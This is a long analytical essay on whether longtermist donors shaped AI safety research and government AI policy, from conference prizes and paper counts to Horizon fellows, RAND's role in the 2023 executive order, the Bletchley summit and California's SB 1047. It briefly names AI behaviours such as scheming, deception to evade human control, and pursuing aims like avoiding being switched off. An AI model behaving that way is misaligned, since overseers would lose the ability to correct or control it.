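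Some people inside the movement share the worry about student groups. *Ideas for improving epistemics in AI safety outreach*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a growing number of university clubs, retreats and workshops in 2022 and 2023 that introduced people to existential risk from AI. Many of the organisers weren't experts in machine learning or AI safety. They wanted to get people working on the problem, which gave them an incentive to worry less about whether their arguments were sound. This is better evidence of influence than most because it comes from someone who wants the recruiting to work. It also concerns students, who have done less research and so have less to give up by changing topics.

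Ahmed and colleagues focus their discussion of grants on the FTX Future Fund. They write that many of its grants strengthened the effective altruist and longtermist communities and extended their influence on how outsiders think about AI. They also observe that the community was "still going strong" after the fund dissolved. This is some evidence against a simple version of the steering claim, in which people study extinction only as long as somebody pays them to. It is consistent with a version in which early funding helps create forums, friendships and careers that later survive without it, but also with the view that these people never needed FTX.

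Ahmed and colleagues describe how the AI safety community maintains itself, but they largely leave out the AI ethics community, which also has conferences, mentors and sympathetic foundations. Without a comparison, readers can't tell whether AI safety recruits differently from other young fields.

In *Introduction for the special issue of “Ideologies of AI”*, Burrell and Metcalf (2024) argue that a few rich industrialists, through their money, influence and beliefs, seem to limit what computer scientists can publish in the field's main outlets. Mainstream conferences do accept work on present harms. *Whose Safety?* counts 4,226 ethics papers at ten conferences between 2020 and 2025, about two-thirds of which appeared at general machine-learning and language-processing venues. But sponsors may not object to a paper on biased hiring software. Burrell and Metcalf are more concerned with papers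 that treat the industry's power as the problem, and counts of accepted papers leave out those that reviewers rejected or researchers were afraid to submit.

### The NeurIPS awards and what followed

The workshop that Gebru criticised in Wired is the clearest case of a donor paying researchers to discuss extinction. According to the organisers' announcement, *NeurIPS ML Safety Workshop 2022*, half of the $100,000 that FTX's charity sponsored was for the best papers. The other half was for researchers who adequately explained how their work related to existential risk from AI, and entrants had to engage with existing arguments about it. The organisers believed that no previous workshop at a top machine-learning conference had emphasised existential risk.

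This supports Gebru better than her own example did, because this prize rewarded a topic, while a prize for the best paper might reward quality. But it paid for a discussion of existential risk, not for an experiment. A researcher who had already finished a paper on making image classifiers robust could add a few paragraphs on existential risk and compete for the money. The prize would then have changed how they described their research without changing what they studied, and anyone who later searched the papers for mentions of extinction would see an apparent shift in research priorities that hadn't happened.

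The deadline for papers was 30 September 2022, according to the ML Safety Newsletter, and FTX filed for bankruptcy six weeks later. The meeting seems to have continued after its sponsor's bankruptcy, since *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) lists NeurIPS ML Safety papers from 2022 to 2024 among its sources.

The Future Fund had announced a larger competition, with prizes of $15,000 to $1.5 million for work that bore on its basic assumptions about the future of AI. After FTX's bankruptcy, a note on the announcement said that the fund was very unlikely to pay, and suggested that entrants save their work for a contest Open Philanthropy would hold in 2023. Open Philanthropy received 135 submissions and, according to *Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, awarded $225,000 across six winning entries. That total was about a seventh of the largest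 single prize the Future Fund had advertised.

After FTX collapsed, a second donor took over part of the programme, and researchers kept studying extinction. If all donor money had stopped, the collapse would have been a good natural experiment, because researchers who studied extinction only for the money would have gone back to other work. Since some funding continued, the fact that researchers stayed is much weaker evidence that they had other reasons.

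Both competitions invited people to change the sponsor's mind, so a winner didn't have to agree that AI was likely to be catastrophic. But the sponsors chose the question, so entrants spent their time on when powerful AI might arrive and how dangerous it might be. A donor can direct a field this way without caring which answer wins.

At least some people close to the funding have since become less enthusiastic about prizes. In *AI safety prizes*, an Effective Altruism Forum discussion from August 2026, one commenter had become more pessimistic about essay prizes since the Future Fund era. The commenter thought prizes were still worth trying, but that their supporters underestimate the work of finding entrants and overestimate the importance of a large prize fund. If that's right, the $100,000 may have mattered less to the researchers it was meant to attract than Gebru thought.

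### How much safety research concerns extinction

If donors have directed the field toward studying extinction risk, its papers should reflect that. Whether they do depends on what counts as a safety paper. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) discuss a simple definition under which a project belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm caused by AI systems. Research on biased hiring software would then qualify. They argue that this definition is in tension with how safety researchers and organisations talk about their field. People who count safety papers have also differed on which ones to include.

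In *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh defined AI safety broadly. They searched two academic databases for papers that combined terms for AI with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align". The search, completed on 1 November 2023, found 2,666 papers, and they found another 117 by following citations from 11 influential ones. They kept 383 after screening and sorted them into eight types of risk.

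The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, such as a classifier that makes mistakes because somebody mislabelled its training data. The smallest dealt with undesirable behaviour. Their examples include whether a machine would let people correct it and what happens if it can rewrite its own code. These are much closer to Yudkowsky's worries. They conclude that safety research covers many immediate and practical problems, and that people who equate it with extinction risk misdescribe it.

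But their method favours that conclusion. "Robust" is an ordinary engineering word, so searching for it returns many papers by people with no interest in extinction. As Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh acknowledge, the review also leaves out LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and most work that hasn't passed peer review. These omissions matter because researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual ecosystem outside the universities, as Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes.

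Their 2026 study covers more of that ecosystem, adding 1,397 papers to the original 383. Many of the new papers come from the websites of 35 laboratories and research groups. The added sources include the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Redwood Research, which longtermist donors support, but also Google, Meta and several universities. One of the two researchers classified every paper from its title and abstract. Even in this larger collection, the most common concern was poor specification of a system, including bad modelling choices and unreliable benchmarks. Fewer papers addressed catastrophic dangers, such as weapons development and more effective cyberattacks.

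Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also found that the language of safety abstracts has moved closer to that of the average ethics abstract over the years, while ethics abstracts have not moved toward safety in the same way. If donors were pulling safety research toward remote speculation, its language would probably have moved away from that of ethics. But the finding is weak evidence because, as Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh point out, AI writing tools may be making all scientific prose more alike.

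*Whose Safety?* defines safety research much more narrowly, as work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems. A language model classified 69,290 conference papers from their titles and abstracts, and labelled 2,182 as safety research. Of these, 72 per cent concerned interpretability, red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) or training models to behave as intended. Only 28 papers, or 1.3 per cent, were mainly about scheming and deception, keeping control of an untrustworthy model, tests for dangerous capabilities, or biological risk.

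That figure is more convincing because it comes from critics who accept Gebru and Torres's history of the field and had no reason to understate its preoccupation with catastrophe. They call the result surprising. Very few peer-reviewed conference papers were about AI systems that scheme, even if donors wanted to fund them.

But a paper's topic doesn't reveal its author's motive. A researcher may study the inside of a neural network because she fears a deceptive superintelligence, yet mention only the network in her abstract. *Whose Safety?* found that 37 per cent of safety abstracts describe no harm. The $50,000 prize was meant to get researchers to state the motives that papers like these leave out.

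The counts also don't settle Gebru's complaint in Wired that the money pushed research toward large general models. Red-teaming a chatbot is research on such a model whether or not the paper mentions extinction. On her account, a field full of practical work on language models may itself be the problem. But much of machine learning turned to language models in the same years without help from longtermists. To attribute the change in safety research to donors, one would have to show that it went further or happened earlier than in comparable fields.

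The timing doesn't identify a cause either. By the count in *Whose Safety?*, safety papers grew as follows:

| Year | Safety papers |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 34 |
| 2021 and 2022 together | 126 |
| 2023 | 160 |
| 2024 | 580 |
| 2025 | 1,282 |

Most of the growth came after the Future Fund had closed. Earlier grants may explain part of it, since a grant can take years to lead to a paper, especially if it pays for a doctorate. Open Philanthropy was also still giving. But ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, the month FTX failed. Researchers then had a widely used system to test, and companies had a reason to fund work on protecting their products. Either the new system or the companies' interest could have produced a steep rise in 2024.

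### Who works with whom

Donors might also have helped to create two separate groups of researchers, each with its own funding. Roytburg and Miller (2025) measured the separation in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. They used keywords and a language model to find 6,442 papers about safety or ethics among 102,329 from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. Only 609 of these, fewer than one in ten, used keywords from both fields.

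Roytburg and Miller then mapped co-authorship among researchers with at least two papers. In 83.1 per cent of collaborations, both authors belonged to the same side. If people had chosen co-authors without regard to side, the figure would have been about half, because the two sides are roughly equal in size. Just 5 per cent of the papers account for more than 85 per cent of the links between the sides. When they removed the 400 best-connected authors, the share of collaborations within one side rose to 90.7 per cent.

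These numbers overstate the division between the two sides. Of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 51 per cent were "mixed", meaning their papers included keywords from both sides. The published percentages for safety authors (73.5) and ethics authors (68.2) combine to give exactly 83.1 only if everyone in the calculation counts as either a safety or an ethics author. So the calculation seems either to leave out the mixed authors or to assign each of them to one side. The safety category also includes robustness and explainability, so it is a poor guide to who worries about extinction.

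Roytburg and Miller didn't record who funded the researchers in their network. Either separate donors or separate methods could produce such a network. A mathematician who studies neural networks and a sociologist who interviews benefit claimants have few reasons to write a paper together, whoever pays them. Adding grant records would help to distinguish the two explanations by showing whether people who work on the same problem are more likely to collaborate when they share a funder.

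### What surveys of experts show

Surveys can measure beliefs that abstracts leave out. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey emailed to 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS. The 111 respondents rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The average rating for "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated" was 1.57 among safety researchers, 3.27 among academics and 3.57 among people in industry.

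That difference is large, but it comes from very few people. Each of the safety researchers' averages is a multiple of one seventh, allowing for rounding, so there were probably seven of them. Most had taken part in the same Cambridge fellowship, which Field was also affiliated with. The response rate was 10 per cent, so the academics who replied may also have been unusually interested in the subject.

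Field found that the respondents least worried about catastrophe were also the least familiar with the ideas of AI safety. Of all respondents, 63 per cent had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or had only heard of it. This is the prediction that advanced systems with different goals will pursue some of the same intermediate aims, such as avoiding being switched off. Field suggests that explaining such ideas better would help. This assumes that learning about them makes people worry, but people who are already worried may seek them out. A critic could add that funded courses teach the vocabulary and the worry together. The survey can't distinguish these explanations because it measured familiarity and belief at the same time.

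Concern about catastrophic risks from AI extends beyond safety researchers. Of Field's respondents, 77 per cent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about these risks, though 43 per cent thought people generally overstate them. A donor is unlikely to have selected or paid most of these respondents.

In 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI and had them look for the sources of their disagreement. The worried group, all specialists, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 per cent. The sceptical group, mostly people with good records as general forecasters, put it at 0.12 per cent. Neither group changed its view much after weeks of discussion.

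The participants' stubborn beliefs are weak evidence that donors can't change what people think, because the exercise offered them arguments rather than careers. They had also had years to make up their minds, unlike a first-year student choosing a subject. In December 2022, Open Philanthropy, a longtermist funder, recommended $6.3 million over three years for the institute's research. That doesn't show that the money affected the results, which included plenty that sceptics could cite.

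Field and the institute did not examine whether people's beliefs were related to who funded them, and none of the paper counts included that comparison. The research on AI safety as a field therefore does not directly measure how longtermist grants affect the people who receive them.

### How to measure the effect of a grant

A study could measure whether the money changed what researchers study by comparing applicants who narrowly won a grant with applicants who narrowly missed one. If a donor scores proposals and funds everything above 70 points, applicants who scored 71 and 69 are probably much alike, and later differences between them are mostly due to the money. A researcher would classify each applicant's papers by topic for several years before and after the decision, without knowing who had won.

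Imagine that before the decision 20 per cent of the papers in each group concern loss of control. Four years later the figure is 50 per cent among the winners and 40 per cent among the people who missed out. The effect of the grants is the winners' change minus the other group's change:

(50 − 20) − (40 − 20) = 10 percentage points

Someone who looked only at the winners would report an effect of 30 points, when the money accounted for only 10. The other 20 points came from things that affected everyone, such as new models or public interest.

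The study would also have to follow unsuccessful applicants who left research. If many of them went into finance while funded applicants stayed, the grants changed who does the work, even if nobody's interests changed. A short questionnaire, given when people applied and again some years later, would show whether their beliefs about extinction changed along with their papers.

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, could make such a study possible by giving an independent researcher confidential access to its rejected applications and the staff's assessments of them. Critics would have good reason to ask for this, and a funder confident that it only supports people who would do the work anyway should have little to fear from the results. A finding that the grants changed nothing might still disappoint the funder, since such grants are hard to justify to a donor who wants to do the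 most good.

### Whether donors only paid first

Whatever these measurements show, defenders of the donors can reply that the risk was real and neglected, that philanthropists paid for research on it when nobody else would, and that companies and governments now pay for it.

Concern about AI risk is older than the donors. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* quotes a 1960 essay by the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned of a catastrophe in which increasingly capable machines would dominate people. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, trace the alignment community to mid-twentieth-century problems in control theory. They add that much of the alignment community now comes from one epistemic community, motivated by existential risk.

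New money also comes from the British government's AI Security Institute, which funds alignment research. Under its earlier name, the AI Safety Institute, it supplied eight of the ten members of the secretariat for the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). Companies have their own reasons to pay for red-teaming and for training models to follow instructions. Both make a chatbot easier to sell, so a firm whose managers had never heard of longtermism would still want them. The reply works well for this part of the field, but less well for research on scheming or on keeping control of untrustworthy models, which brings in customers less directly.

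Critics can answer that the new funders took over an agenda the donors had already set. Ahmed and colleagues describe members of the safety community moving into technology companies, universities and policy organisations, where they still shape the discussion. UCLA DataX's *7 Questions With Shazeda Ahmed* makes the related point that familiar stories about AI help determine how governments fund research. If a government institute hires people who learned the subject on donors' fellowships and asks them what to study, its spending isn't independent evidence that the donors chose well.

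The claim that donors steered research is partly right even if companies and governments would eventually have taken up AI risk without them. In that case, the donors brought the subject forward by some years, and during those years they had a large say in who became an expert. Whether this helped or distorted research depends mostly on whether the danger is real, which we can't learn from the history of the grants.

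## Checking whether the money changed what governments do

Influence on governments is easier to trace than influence on researchers, because laws and executive orders have dates and texts. An investigator can compare what officials were planning before a donor's advisers arrived with what they did afterwards. Four episodes allow at least a rough comparison: the placement of advisers in Washington in 2022 and 2023, Britain's AI summit in 2023, a California safety bill in 2024, and the American dispute over AI regulation in 2025 and 2026.

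### The Horizon fellows

The Horizon Institute for Public Service trains people with technical knowledge for policy work, part-time over about ten weeks, then helps them find a post in a Senate office, a federal department or a think tank and funds them there for a year or two. Open Philanthropy incubated the programme and provided almost $3 million for its first class in 2022, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023).

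Politico reported in October 2023 that Open Philanthropy was funding more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Lazzaro (2023) summarised the report for Fortune in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*. Three senators who were helping Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, prepare AI legislation each had a fellow working on AI or a related issue. Another fellow had gone straight from OpenAI to Senator Richard Blumenthal's office. Critics feared that the fellows would keep Congress focused on long-term risks and away from rules that would restrict companies sooner.

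Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's director, told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that the fellows and their hosts decide what to work on, and that Horizon turns down donors who want a specific policy outcome. One fellow helped run a government programme of free Covid tests, and others have worked on a present harm of AI by auditing tools for equity. Zwetsloot chose these examples himself, and turning down such donors doesn't prevent Horizon from selecting fellows who already worry about catastrophe.

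It is also hard to say how much of Horizon's money comes from Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Tax filings collected in Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* record $30.1 million in grants from 2022 to 2024. The couple's foundation, Good Ventures, gave $11.8 million, or 39 per cent. Another 59 per cent came through institutions such as the National Philanthropic Trust and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which hold accounts for donors and pass on money at their request. The filings don't name those donors. Open Philanthropy has made grants through a fund at the Silicon Valley foundation, so the couple's share could be well above 39 per cent.

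The fellows had access. In their position paper for AlgorithmWatch, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp go further and infer "direct institutional influence channels" from one placement. A fellow joined Senator Martin Heinrich's office in 2022, and Schumer later chose Heinrich to help lead the Senate's work on AI. But Heinrich had co-founded the Senate's AI caucus in 2019, so Schumer already had an obvious reason to pick him.

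In its May 2024 plan, Schumer's group proposed spending $32 billion a year on AI research and development and left most regulation to the Senate's committees. Congress then passed no general AI law. If the donors wanted strict federal rules to prevent catastrophe, they didn't get them. Congress had been failing to pass a general privacy law since long before Horizon existed, so the fellows probably weren't the reason that present harms also went unregulated, as the critics had feared. Without the fellows, the group would probably have published much the same plan, perhaps with less about catastrophic risk.

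Lazzaro reports that Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022, about 23 times what the first class of fellows cost. The ratio understates the fellows' potential influence, because a fellow may draft a senator's questions, while a lobbyist has to get an appointment first. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, an assessment written for donors, reports that everyone who had finished the fellowship remained in policy or public service. Founders Pledge counts this as success, but a critic could cite it as evidence of lasting influence.

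### RAND and the 2023 executive order

President Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* on 30 October 2023. RAND, a think tank that has advised the American government since the 1940s, had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year, according to VentureBeat. Its chief executive, Jason Matheny, and its senior information scientist, Jeff Alstott, had both worked in Biden's White House.

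That December, Politico reported that RAND staff had given the White House "substantial" written drafts and were particularly involved in section 4, on safety and security. A RAND spokesperson described the work as initial recommendations for some provisions. Senator Ted Cruz (2024), then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, included both accounts in a letter to Matheny. Cruz added that all six policy recommendations Alstott had made to Congress on 19 September 2023 were in the order six weeks later.

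That is good evidence that people at a think tank with longtermist funding helped to write government policy, but it doesn't show how much of the policy they wrote. The order sets out eight principles and, by the count in Stanford HAI's *By the Numbers* (2023), 150 requirements. Only the first principle is about safety and security. Others support collective bargaining, consumer protection and privacy, and one condemns the use of AI to deepen discrimination in hiring, housing and healthcare. If longtermists had captured the order, it would presumably have said less about issues like housing discrimination.

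Counting requirements understates RAND's part, though. Most of the order instructs federal agencies to write guidance or reports, but section 4 required private companies developing "dual-use foundation models" to tell the government about their training and the results of their safety tests. The order defines these models as broadly trained ones with at least tens of billions of parameters that perform well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security or public health. It gives three examples: helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A defence official with no interest in the far future could have written the first two, but the third is much closer to the original concerns of AI safety.

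In July 2023, before Alstott testified, the White House had already obtained voluntary promises from seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, to test their models for biological and cyber risks and to share information about them. Officials might also have consulted Matheny and Alstott as former colleagues, whoever was funding RAND. So even without the grant, the order would probably have included testing of large models. It is less certain that the order would have required companies to report, or defined the covered models in such detail. Comparing RAND's drafts with the White House's own earlier versions would show whether those provisions came from RAND.

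Open Philanthropy kept supporting RAND. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation* (2025) records a further $2.5 million for Matheny to spend at his discretion, partly on training people in technology policy and partly on a new centre for research on China.

### Britain's taskforce and the Bletchley summit

In March 2023 the British government proposed to leave AI to its existing regulators. In April it promised £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce, whose announced aims included making Britain competitive in large models and promoting their safe use. By September this had become the Frontier AI Taskforce and was focused on testing the most capable models for dangers. An investigator can therefore compare the government's policy before and after new advisers arrived, and see that it changed.

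Taxpayers supplied the £100 million, but donors had earlier funded some of the organisations and careers that the government drew on. One of the taskforce's partners was ARC Evals, a non-profit now called METR that tested models for dangerous abilities. Paul Christiano, who founded its parent organisation, joined the taskforce's advisory board, as did Yoshua Bengio and three national security officials, including the director of the intelligence agency GCHQ. The taskforce's chairman, Ian Hogarth, had warned in the Financial Times that April about a race toward "God-like AI". He was a technology investor with his own money, some of it in Anthropic, and his opinion did not depend on a grant.

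The summit at Bletchley Park followed on 1 and 2 November. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration with the European Union. The declaration warns of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models and also mentions fairness, bias and privacy, but it created no legal duties. Britain turned the taskforce into a permanent AI Safety Institute, the most lasting result of the episode.

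Politico's European edition had argued in September that Silicon Valley "doomers" were shaping the government's plans. Just before the summit, more than 100 organisations, including the Trades Union Congress, signed an open letter calling it a "missed opportunity" because it left out the workers and communities AI already affects. In its published scope for the summit, the government said that other national and international processes were better suited to dealing with bias, discrimination and misinformation. That division of work is reasonable if those processes are strong, but in Britain it left these harms to regulators who had received no comparable new funding.

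Other causes could explain much of the change. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March, and Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May and warned about AI. Later that month the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and the government's statement afterward mentioned existential threats. All three companies had received early money from people on Gebru's list, so critics can trace an indirect link from the donors to the prime minister. But any prime minister would probably have met the heads of the leading AI companies that spring, and Sunak also wanted Britain to lead on something internationally after leaving the EU. Even without longtermist money, Britain would probably have set up a taskforce and perhaps held a summit. The donors' most likely contribution was a supply of people who could test models within months, which made catastrophic risk the easiest subject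 to start on.

The emphasis on severe dangers survived the change of government. In February 2025 Labour renamed the institute the AI Security Institute and narrowed the emphasis further, saying the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. This suggests that national security now sustains the policy. But the donors could have influenced Labour too, since Open Philanthropy recommended $636,000 over two years to the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank close to the party, for AI governance papers, roundtables and policy briefings.

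### California's SB 1047

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 computing operations, a threshold that also appears in the 2023 executive order. The bill would have required developers to write safety plans, hire outside auditors and be able to shut their models down. The plans would have had to address "critical harms", such as mass casualties or cyberattacks that cause at least $500 million in damage.

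The bill had three official sponsors, which in California are organisations that propose a bill, help to write it and campaign for it. One was the political arm of the Center for AI Safety. Open Philanthropy had given millions of dollars to the center itself, which has a separate political arm because American tax law restricts lobbying by charities. The grants therefore didn't directly pay for the campaign, but they helped to build the organisation behind it. Another sponsor, the youth group Encode Justice, began by campaigning against software that assesses defendants for bail, a classic concern of AI ethics.

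In a review of research on existential risk from AI, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) write that the Center for AI Safety "co-drafted" SB 1047 and that its framing was "distinctly alarmist". They cite critics who say such proposals steer American policy toward speculative threats. The session's other bills are a fair test of that charge because the same legislators and governor dealt with them. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024, and his office said he had signed 17 bills on generative AI in the preceding month.

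| Bill | Subject | Result in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Catastrophic harm from the largest models | Newsom vetoed it |
| AB 2013 | Public summaries of training data | Became law |
| SB 942 | Labels and detection tools for AI-made images, video and audio | Became law |
| AB 2602 | Contracts for digital copies of performers | Became law |
| SB 926 | Sexual deepfakes of real people | Became law |
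| SB 1120 | Health insurers' use of AI in deciding what care to cover | Became law |
| AB 2930 | Discrimination by automated decision systems | Died without a final vote |

The bill with longtermist backing failed while several on present harms passed, which counts heavily against the idea that donors had captured California's government. But these results don't show that the state gave the AI ethics community what it wanted, because AB 2930, the bill closest to that community's original concerns, also failed. Lawmakers found it easier to protect actors and the victims of deepfakes than to regulate every employer who screens applicants with software. Business groups had fought AB 2930, and their opposition explains its failure without any longtermist involvement.

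Newsom's reasons for the veto resemble part of Gebru and Torres's engineering argument. He objected that SB 1047 regulated models by their size and cost, whether or not they were used in high-risk settings, and that a smaller, specialised model might be just as dangerous. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had also opposed the bill. Anthropic asked for changes and then said that the amended version's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, while Elon Musk supported it. The companies the bill would have affected most were therefore divided, though most of the industry sided with Newsom.

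Wiener would probably still have introduced a bill without the center, since he had published an outline of one in September 2023. But the detailed text, and perhaps the bill's passage through both houses, owed a good deal to sponsors who could supply experts and campaigners. The effort also contributed to a later law. After vetoing the bill, Newsom asked a group of academics for advice, and in September 2025 he signed SB 53, a milder law by Wiener that requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Of the four episodes, this is the one in which donors' money most plausibly led to binding rules, though they were much weaker than the sponsors had first wanted.

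### Opponents of regulation make the same charge

In his letter to RAND, Cruz uses facts that Politico had reported to argue a different case from Politico's, that the 2023 order was a plan to control speech and protect established AI companies from competition. He cites the $16 million that Open Philanthropy gave RAND in 2023, Matheny's seat on Horizon's board and his place on the trust that helps oversee Anthropic, though Matheny had left the trust nine months before the letter. Cruz also calls Open Philanthropy "the charitable arm of these AI companies", which reverses the relationship, since Moskovitz made his fortune at Facebook and had bought shares in Anthropic.

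One of its footnotes cites "The Siren Song of 'AI Safety'", an essay by Brian Chen of Data & Society, a research institute that usually criticises technology companies from the left. The senator wanted less regulation but still drew on an essay by a critic who wanted more.

Cruz also says the donors' network has the concerns that Gebru and Torres say it neglects. Most of his letter is about misinformation, and he objects to what he calls "woke" safety standards. He argues that Open Philanthropy's money helped the government police present harms, while critics on the left argue that the same money helped the government ignore them. At least one of these descriptions of RAND's influence must be badly incomplete.

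Conservative newspapers have continued the argument. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* (2025) described Horizon's $2.9 million in seed money and linked effective altruists to support for limits on advanced chip exports to China. The newspaper's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) used government records to show that Matheny, while in the White House, had hired Benjamin Buchanan from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Open Philanthropy had given that center $97 million between 2019 and 2021, nearly all its funding. Buchanan then helped design the export limits, which Anthropic later urged the Trump administration to keep.

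The records also weaken the charge. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary, but the federal government reimbursed it every month, so Open Philanthropy wasn't paying for his work in the White House. Buchanan told the Washington Examiner that he followed all the ethics rules and answered only to Biden and senior staff. Trump's first administration had already restricted sales of chip technology to the Chinese companies Huawei and SMIC, and both parties wanted to slow China's progress, so some export limits were likely even without Buchanan, though perhaps not the same ones.

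Proof that Open Philanthropy's grant to RAND had produced the reporting rule would not settle what the government should do with the rule. A critic on the left would ask the government to replace it with one about discrimination or labour, while Cruz would ask the government to repeal it without replacing it. Choosing between them requires evidence about whether reporting makes anyone safer and what it costs a small company. Both sides assume that the rule protects powerful companies. If that were true, those companies would be expected to support rules of this kind, but most of them opposed SB 1047. Anthropic gave the bill guarded support, so the assumption fits Anthropic better than the industry as a whole.

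Critics on the left also attribute policies to the wrong people. Bareis and colleagues write that ties between Peter Thiel, Marc Andreessen and Vice President JD Vance have helped to bring existential risk "into the center of US policymaking". But Andreessen has spent years arguing against fear of AI, and Vance said at an AI policy event in July 2025 that "if we regulate ourselves to death we should blame our own leaders" (Fortune, 2025). Treating these men and the Center for AI Safety as one influence makes it hard to explain why they wanted opposite things from SB 1047.

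### Industry's own access and money

After January 2025, opponents of regulation had less need for fellows because several of them held office. David Sacks, a venture capitalist, became Trump's AI adviser. He and Sriram Krishnan, formerly of Andreessen Horowitz, helped produce the administration's AI Action Plan, according to Fortune (2025). By May 2026, Sacks was also co-chairing the president's council of science advisers. The Revolving Door Project complained in *PCAST is Another Lever of Corporate Influence* (2026) that the council's new appointees included only one scientist, alongside billionaires and people from large technology and cryptocurrency companies. In October 2025, Sacks accused Anthropic of spreading fear to obtain rules that would help it against competitors.

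Industry also set up its own campaign funds. Leading the Future, a political committee that opposes state regulation of AI, started in August 2025 with support from Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It reported raising $125 million that year. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored an AI safety law and was running for Congress. Meta formed separate committees. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

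On these figures, the opponents of regulation had about six times as much as Anthropic gave the other side. Other donors gave to both sides, so the true ratio may differ. It is also unclear whether to count Anthropic's gift as longtermist or commercial money. Sacks would call it an attempt to buy favourable rules, and a critic of effective altruism might trace it to the company's first investors, but by 2026 Anthropic was spending money from commercial investors and customers. Critics on the left mostly look at the larger commercial sums. Data & Society's *One Year Later* (2026), a panel on the administration's technology policy, began with money, and the moderator put American AI companies' spending in the previous year at around $300 billion.

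People with money and access haven't reliably got the policies they wanted. In 2025 Cruz championed a ban on state AI laws that would originally have lasted ten years. That July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a budget bill. Safety groups with longtermist funding had opposed the ban, but so had child-protection campaigners, most of the states' attorneys general and several Republican governors. The opposition was so broad that it would almost certainly have won without the safety groups. In December Trump signed an order directing the justice department to challenge state AI laws in court, which gave the industry part of what Congress had refused it.

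Then the administration changed course on testing. Fortune (2026) reported in May that Trump's team, which had presented itself as the opposite of Biden's, was about to adopt many of Biden's AI policies. In June, Trump signed an order that gives federal agencies 60 days to set up a classified process for evaluating the most capable models, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). The National Security Agency decides which models qualify, and the Commerce Department's standards institute helps develop classified benchmarks. Biden's 2023 order had asked the same institute for benchmarks of dangerous capabilities.

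The Trump administration's record is probably the best available indication of what a government would do without longtermist advice. Trump had revoked Biden's 2023 order, and his AI policy came largely from investors who disliked the safety movement, yet within 18 months of taking office he wanted the government to test frontier models. An American government would therefore probably have come to testing eventually, regardless of who funded RAND. But the 2026 framework for developers is voluntary, whereas Biden's order required them to report. On this comparison, donor-funded advisers may have brought testing forward by a few years and made part of it compulsory.

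The comparison is imperfect because those advisers never left Washington. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) shows that the programme was still recruiting in July 2026, with base salaries of $78,000 to more than $190,000. Its past hosts include the commerce department, the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party and the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation. Some of its former fellows may well have advised on Trump's order too.

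## Measuring whether extinction warnings draw attention from present harms

Critics usually say that extinction warnings take "attention" from present harms, but voters, journalists, researchers and legislators give attention in different ways. A voter can easily worry about two dangers at once, but a researcher who spends a year on deceptive models can't spend the same year on biased hiring software, and a parliament has a limited number of sitting days. Extinction warnings could therefore reduce the news coverage, research or legislation devoted to present harms without reducing public concern about them.

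### The pause letter and the reply

The dispute became prominent in the spring of 2023. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and has collected 31,810 signatures. The letter cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", the paper that led to Gebru's departure from Google, and several of the paper's authors objected. One of them, Margaret Mitchell, said in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have". She also thought the letter's priorities suited the institute's supporters. The Musk Foundation was one of the institute's major donors.

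The joint reply published by DAIR (2023) on 31 March names three harms already under way. Companies exploit workers and take data without permission to build products that enrich a few firms. Synthetic media reproduce oppression and make information less reliable. Power is becoming concentrated in very few hands. The reply says it is "dangerous to distract ourselves with a fantasized AI-enabled utopia or apocalypse". It calls for laws that make companies disclose their training data and take responsibility for their products' outputs, and for gig workers, artists and the people who filter chatbots' outputs to have a say.

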